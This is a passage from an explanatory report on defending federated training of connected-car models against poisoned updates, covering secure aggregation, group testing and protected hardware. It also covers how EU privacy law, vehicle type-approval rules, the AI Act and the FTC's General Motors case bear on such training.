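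For example, a carmaker could train on its own labelled pictures and publish the resulting update as a reference. If the reference is (+0.6, −0.8), multiplying it by the honest update above, parameter by parameter, and adding the products gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The insider's update gives −1, so a rule that the sum must be positive would reject it. Less blatant malicious updates could pass, and an honest car that has driven only on ice might fail, although the system assumes that honest updates always pass. FedTrident and the median don't fit this design because they depend on comparing updates, and here each update is checked alone.

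Security also depends on the other cars. Under the paper's error-correction formula, a round of 20 cars can tolerate six malicious ones. If seven colluded, they could combine their shares and reconstruct an honest car's update. In the road-surface experiments, about 38% of rounds include seven or more malicious cars.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, trained a handwritten-digit classifier in 2.4 seconds per round, and that it was as accurate as one trained without an attack. Larger models would be harder to train this way because each share is as long as the update. In a round of 20 cars training ResNet-18, each car would send 19 shares, totalling at least 800 MB, and receive as much from the others.

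### Splitting the trust between two servers

Two servers run by separate organisations can do most of this work for the cars. A car with an update of +10 sends 63 to one server and 47 to the other, which add up to 110 and wrap around at 100 to give 10. Each server sees only a random number. Each adds up the shares it receives from all the cars, and the servers then combine their two totals. Cars don't need to share masks with one another, so a car that loses its connection in a tunnel doesn't hold up the rest. ELSA works this way and also checks the size of each update.

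The servers can check updates jointly much more efficiently than a single server can, but they could read every update if they combined their records. Lycklama and colleagues report from discussions with companies that organisations have struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit as the second party. A carmaker might share the job with a road authority or a certification body, but it would have to persuade car owners that the two were independent of each other.

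Only one test on transport data bears directly on these trade-offs, and it divided the computation in this general way. Mia and Amini also trained their small traffic-light classifier with multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. With the fastest of four protocols, 50 rounds of plain averaging took 4.05 hours, or about 5 minutes per round. FLTrust, which compares each update with the server's own, took 13.99 hours, or about 17 minutes per round, and needed 14 times as many communications.

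These times come from a single ordinary computer, so dedicated servers would be faster. The study reports accuracy under attack only for training without this protection. The test therefore shows that a small traffic model's updates can be checked while hidden from the server, and roughly how much computing time this adds, but it doesn't show that the method would make a fleet safe.

### Testing groups of cars

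In FedGT, the server learns the total update from each of several small, overlapping groups of cars and tests the model that each total produces. Suppose nine cars are arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each row and each column forming a group. If only the second row and the third column produce bad models, the car in both groups is probably responsible. The six totals don't reveal any single car's update.

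Several insiders make it harder for the server to tell which cars are malicious. If 30% of the cars are malicious, both of an honest car's three-car groups will include an insider about 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51). The server would then exclude that car along with the insiders, even if its tests never made a mistake. In practice the tests would make mistakes, because a model trained by three cars reflects the roads they have driven on, and a group with the only snow-country car might look poisoned.

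The method gives up some privacy, since a total of three updates hides each car's update less well than a total of 20. A dishonest server could also choose groups that expose a single car. If one group contains cars A, B and C and another contains only A and B, subtracting the totals reveals C's update. Cars would therefore need to see the list of groups before taking part. Each car would also have to prove that it submitted the same update to both of its groups, because an insider could otherwise send an honest update to one and a false one to the other.

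### Inspecting updates inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, and produce a signed statement of which program is running there. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested this in 2016 for the small program that sets up participants' keys. A server could run all of FedTrident in a sealed area. Cars would encrypt their updates so that only that program could read them, and it would release only the combined model and the list of banned cars. Every row of the table above would become "yes", without the extra computation that proofs require.

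Owners would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the program, instead of the carmaker. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed areas by observing side effects such as timing, so these areas offer weaker protection than cryptography. The program would also need a lot of memory, since FedTrident keeps a running total for every car.

Protected hardware in the car would prove that the update came from the approved training software, so an insider could no longer enlarge or rewrite it. But the pictures and labels come from outside that hardware, so the software would still train on a picture of a flooded road labeled "dry".

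### Does noise added for privacy also stop an attacker?

Differential privacy limits snoopers by clipping each contribution and adding noise. Clipping a car's whole update also limits attackers, but only as a cap on the update's size would, so it doesn't stop flipped labels. An insider can skip the clipping in their own car, and a server that sees only the total can't clip individual updates. Enforcing the clipping would therefore require *RoFL*'s proofs or something similar.

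The differential privacy guarantee itself offers some protection against a lone insider, but not against a large group. If it covers all of a car's data over the whole of training, one car can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Suppose ε is 1 and honest training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that mistakes most flooded roads for dry ones. One insider could raise that chance to about 0.27%. Six could raise it to as much as 40%, because the limit multiplies with each car (e⁶ is about 403). With 30, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it sets no limit.

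Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against attacks on rare examples, because it makes a model less able to memorise them. But noise affects honest and malicious updates alike, so it also makes the model less able to memorise what it needs from the one honest car that has seen a flooded gravel road.

### What a carmaker has to choose between

Moving cars don't stay connected long enough to use some of these methods. If a roadside unit reaches 300 metres in each direction, a car at 50 km/h is in range for about 43 seconds. Sending a masked ResNet-18 update of 29 MB in that time requires about 5.5 megabits per second, which is realistic. Sending the 3.2 GB needed with *RoFL*'s proofs would require nearly 600 megabits per second.

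Parked cars have more time. A car on home Wi-Fi could spend 50 minutes overnight on proofs for MobileNet-V3 without losing its connection in a tunnel. But then mainly owners with a driveway and good Wi-Fi would take part, and the model would learn less from the roads that other people use. Computing for hours also takes power, which an electric car would draw from its battery unless it was charging.

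For the road-surface classifier, a carmaker should probably let the server inspect individual updates, ideally inside protected hardware and with an outside auditor, because those updates reveal little to someone who only reads them and flipped labels do measurable harm. For a model that learns from coordinates, where privacy is the greater worry, the carmaker should hide the updates, limit their size, and rely mainly on testing the finished model to catch poisoning.

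Road operators with data centres can compute the proofs and stay connected for long periods, but masks protect them less because each total combines so few updates. If they already let an independent auditor examine their training records, that auditor could also run the second server.

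## What privacy law and vehicle-safety rules require of joint training

A carmaker needs a legal basis to let its server read individual updates. If it hides them from the server, it must still be able to show that the finished model is safe. Two privacy laws apply in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and the ePrivacy Directive protects the devices they use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, publishes guidance on both, but courts ultimately decide what the laws mean.

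### Keeping the images in the car

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) advise carmakers to process data inside the vehicle wherever possible. The EDPB's summary *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (June 2026) repeats this advice. Some local processing falls outside the GDPR because it serves a purely personal purpose, such as showing drivers how to save fuel.

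Joint training probably doesn't qualify for that exemption, since the carmaker decides what the car trains on and the result goes to other people's cars. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote the briefing *Federated Learning* (2025) with the Spanish regulator. The briefing says that training on personal data inside a device still needs a legal basis, clear information for the people concerned, and proper security, and that federated learning doesn't reduce the amount of data each device uses.

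The ePrivacy Directive separately requires anyone who stores information in a connected car, or reads information from it, to get the user's prior consent, as they normally would for a phone. There are exceptions for transmitting a communication and for providing an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies to any kind of data, as the EDPB notes, so a carmaker could need consent to collect updates even if it proved that they were anonymous.

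This assumes that sending an update counts as reading information from the car. In a consultation draft on the directive, the EDPB said that an app can use information inside a device without triggering the rule, but that sending out anything derived from that information may trigger it. The final version, *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2024), also covers local processing, and Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* reports that locally generated information is within its scope. An update fits that description, although the draft's examples don't include one. A carmaker might argue that training is part of the driver assistance the owner asked for, but the assistance works without that car's update.

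Consent must be separate from the contract to buy the car, and an owner who refuses must still be able to drive it. Consent covers only the purposes the user was told about. In the EDPB's example, a carmaker that collects data for maintenance may not pass it to an insurer without asking again. By the same reasoning, consent to record images for emergency braking wouldn't cover using them for training. Because consent makes participation voluntary, an attacker can enrol every car it controls.

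#### People outside the car

A driver can't consent on behalf of pedestrians filmed by the car's cameras. The connected-vehicle guidelines exclude cameras that film public places, because national laws on such filming differ. The guidelines therefore don't cover the images that most perception models need.

To use images of pedestrians, a carmaker would probably have to rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the interest must be lawful, specific and real, there must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Federated learning helps with the second condition because the images stay in the car. But people also have a right to object, and a pedestrian who doesn't know which car filmed them can hardly use it.

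Records of a driver's behaviour can also cause legal problems, because speed combined with an exact location may reveal an offence. The EDPB says that processing such data outside the vehicle is generally forbidden. Driving models learn from these records, and it is an open question whether an update that blends thousands of them counts as processing them outside the vehicle.

### When an update or a model is personal data

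The most recent guidance on anonymity is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the final text may differ.

Under the draft, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person or if nobody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The risk of identification only has to be insignificant, not zero. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. An update might be personal data for a carmaker that can link it to a customer's account, but anonymous for a university that receives it without any identifier. A cloud company that runs the server on the carmaker's instructions can't rely on the university's argument, because the EDPB would judge the data from the carmaker's point of view.

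Secure aggregation doesn't guarantee anonymity either. Under the draft, totals can still relate to individuals if some technique can extract information about those individuals. A total of 1,000 cars' updates is therefore much more likely to qualify as anonymous than a total of three. A contract that forbids reconstruction can support technical protection but can't replace it.

One of the draft's tests closely resembles differential privacy. Suppose a model trained on journeys lets someone infer that a certain driver visits a clinic, and the carmaker retrains it without that driver's records. The inference came from the driver's own data if it no longer works, and from general knowledge about the population if it still does, perhaps because most people on the driver's street use the clinic. Differential privacy limits how much the results can differ between training with and without the driver's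 records, so a strong guarantee covering everything a car recorded would be good evidence of anonymity. The driver-monitoring system described earlier would provide very little such evidence, because its total ε is about 49 and it protects only single images.

The EDPB considers a trained model anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data from its parameters and the risk of its outputs revealing personal data are both insignificant. A road-surface classifier's outputs, such as "wet" or "icy", reveal almost nothing about anyone. Its parameters need more care because every participant receives them, and regulators may expect tougher tests of a widely available model than of one available only to a company's employees.

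The carmaker has to document those tests. A regulator can look for details of who tried which attacks, and for the ratio of training data to model parameters. The road-surface study used 58,800 images and a model with about 11.2 million parameters, or roughly 190 parameters per image. That is enough to memorise some details of the images, but it doesn't show that the model has done so. The EDPB points out that a failed attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack. If the documents don't show that the protection works, the regulator can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted an image.

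The EDPS likewise warns against assuming that either updates or models are anonymous. It expects reconstruction from updates to be impossible in most cases, which agrees with the experiments on large batches and many local steps. But the carmaker has to assess the updates as well as the final model, a step that pooled training doesn't involve.

Anonymity also matters if the training was unlawful, for instance because the consent was invalid. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case how the breach affects its use, and another carmaker that adopts the model should first check where it came from. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use. The carmaker responsible for the breach would still have to answer for it.

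### The American case against General Motors

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case alleging that General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar collected and sold precise location and driving-behaviour data from millions of vehicles without properly informing drivers or obtaining their consent. The agency noted that such data can be used to set insurance rates. It alleged that GM sometimes recorded the data every three seconds, according to ArcaMax.

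The FTC made the settlement final on 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026). GM paid no financial penalty, but for five years it may not give drivers' locations or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, it must obtain express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions, such as sending a location to emergency services. It must also let US consumers request a copy of their data or its deletion.

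Federated learning would not have prevented the alleged sales, since GM could have trained every model inside the cars and still sold the journey records. The order matters for any joint training GM runs because it covers using data as well as collecting it. Whether it covers training that keeps the raw data in the car depends on how it defines collection and use. The order binds only GM, but it shows other carmakers what the FTC objects to.

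### Approving a car whose model keeps changing

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a carmaker can't sell a new model until an authority has approved it. This system suits brakes and headlamps, which stay much the same after approval. UN Regulations 155 and 156 extend approval to cybersecurity and software, and the EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024.

Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, which an authority certifies for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must assess risks, including those from suppliers and external systems that interact with the car, and must test its protective measures. It must also monitor for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the authority at least once a year.

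An annex to the regulation lists threats the carmaker must consider, including Sybil attacks but not poisoned training data. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and a training server is an external system that changes what the car does. The most natural reading is that a carmaker using joint training must also assess poisoning.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. Its definition of an update includes a change of configuration parameters, so a new set of model parameters sent to customers' cars almost certainly qualifies. Before sending it, the carmaker must check whether it affects any approved system, record the result, and identify the vehicles that will receive it. The carmaker must also protect the update from tampering on the way. A digital signature does this, but it can't detect whether the model was poisoned during training.

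Neither regulation prohibits training with outside participants. The simplest way to comply is to keep two copies of the model in each car. One copy learns from new images and has no influence on driving. The other drives the car and changes only when the carmaker releases a tested version. The authority can then treat each release like any other software update, regardless of who contributed to it.

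Training without a server is much harder to reconcile with type approval. If cars average their models whenever they meet, and drive with the result, every car soon runs a different version that nobody has tested. The carmaker then couldn't record which software each car runs, as Regulation 156 requires.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is more explicit about poisoning. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or pre-trained components.

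The article's wording does not clearly cover attacks by participants in federated learning. An insider has valid credentials, so it may not count as an "unauthorised" third party, although nobody authorised it to send false updates. A false update is neither training data nor, strictly speaking, a pre-trained component. A court would probably look at the article's purpose and include both insiders and false updates.

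It also doesn't prescribe a defence. The EDPS suggests that detecting outliers usually mitigates poisoned data, but the road-surface experiments showed that this is too optimistic for label flipping. The briefing also describes a method that places more trust in participants whose data resembles that of the others, so the only car that has driven in snow would be trusted less.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, however. The Act leaves vehicles to type-approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI used for safety. Until such rules exist, a carmaker's duty to guard against poisoning comes mainly from Regulation 155.

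Road operators are in a different position, because the Act lists safety components used to manage road traffic as high-risk. A jointly trained forecast used only to tell drivers how long a journey will take is probably not a safety component, but one used to decide when to close a tunnel to prevent a dangerous queue could well be. A detector of false vehicle messages is a borderline case, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity and such a detector also prevents crashes.

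These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but changes made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already in service by the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that launches a high-risk joint forecast today may therefore have until August 2030, unless it significantly changes the system's design after 2 December 2027.

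### Who answers for a poisoned model?

Suppose a carmaker uses a road-surface classifier to decide how early emergency braking should begin. An attacker exploits a flaw in thousands of customers' cars and relabels the cars' pictures of flooded roads as dry. The server averages the cars' model updates, the carmaker releases the new model across the EU, and some cars brake too late. The table shows what each party was required to do.

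| Stage | Duty | Who had it | Main source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Assess the risk of an attack through the cars or the server | Carmaker | UN Regulation 155 |
| Before training | Assess the risk to people's privacy | Carmaker, with any partner that shares control of the data | GDPR |
| Before release | Check the effect on approved systems and keep a record | Carmaker | UN Regulation 156 |
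| After release | Watch for attacks, respond and report | Carmaker | UN Regulation 155 |
| Once the danger is known | Inform the authorities and correct or recall the cars | Carmaker | EU type-approval law |

The table does not list customers. These rules do not require owners to notice that malware has changed the labels in their cars. A company that runs the server for the carmaker must fulfil its contract and keep personal data secure, but the carmaker remains responsible for the vehicle.

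If two carmakers trained the model together and the attack came through only one brand's cars, each would still have to recall its own vehicles. The carmaker whose cars weren't used in the attack couldn't avoid its recall by blaming the other's fleet, but it might recover its costs from the other company if their contract allowed it.

A recall might need only another software update. Regulation 156 requires a car to return to the earlier version, or to a safe state, when an update fails or stops halfway. A poisoned model installs without error, so it wouldn't trigger this safeguard, and the carmaker would need to have kept a clean version to send out. If the attack had been running for months, finding a clean one could be difficult.

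People injured in a crash could also claim compensation. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. An attack therefore wouldn't reduce what the carmaker owed the victim, though the carmaker could sue the attacker if they were identified.

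### Records that help investigators and expose drivers

To find out which cars poisoned the model, investigators would want every update, the identity of the car that sent it and the images it was computed from. But under the GDPR, a company may keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker both to be able to analyse attacks using data from its vehicles and to respect drivers' privacy, particularly their consent, while doing so.

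All 1,200 updates in the road-surface experiment would fill about 52 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. The difficulty is privacy, because keeping updates labelled by car would help anyone who wants to reconstruct journeys. It would also let the server's operator follow a vehicle from round to round, which pseudonym certificates are meant to prevent.

Keeping only a digital fingerprint of each update would be safer. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints would take up less than 40 kilobytes. Someone could use a fingerprint to prove that an update presented later is the one the car sent, but not to tell whether the update was poisoned or to subtract it from the model.

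A carmaker could instead encrypt the updates and split the key with an independent auditor, so that neither could read them alone. The carmaker would still have to decide how long to keep the updates. A month might be enough to catch flipped labels, which show up in tests, but a backdoor could stay hidden for years. A carmaker could justify keeping updates to a road-surface model for as long as the model is in use, because they reveal little, but keeping updates to a model trained on coordinates that long would be much harder to justify.

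The images are likely to disappear first in any case. The EDPB wants personal data that is no longer needed to be deleted when a car is sold, and a car may not have room to keep old images. Once they are gone, nobody can repeat the car's training to check its update. Records of the process, such as model versions, test results and the reasons for each ban, are easier to keep because they need not contain anyone's images or journeys. The draft on anonymisation asks companies to keep similar records of how they made data anonymous and how they tested it.

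For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require makers to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. The Act has no rule on how much of a participant's update belongs in a log. The EDPB promised in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) to issue joint guidelines with the Commission during 2026 on how the Act and data-protection law apply together. Road operators that launch a new high-risk system from December 2027 will need to know how much of each update to log.
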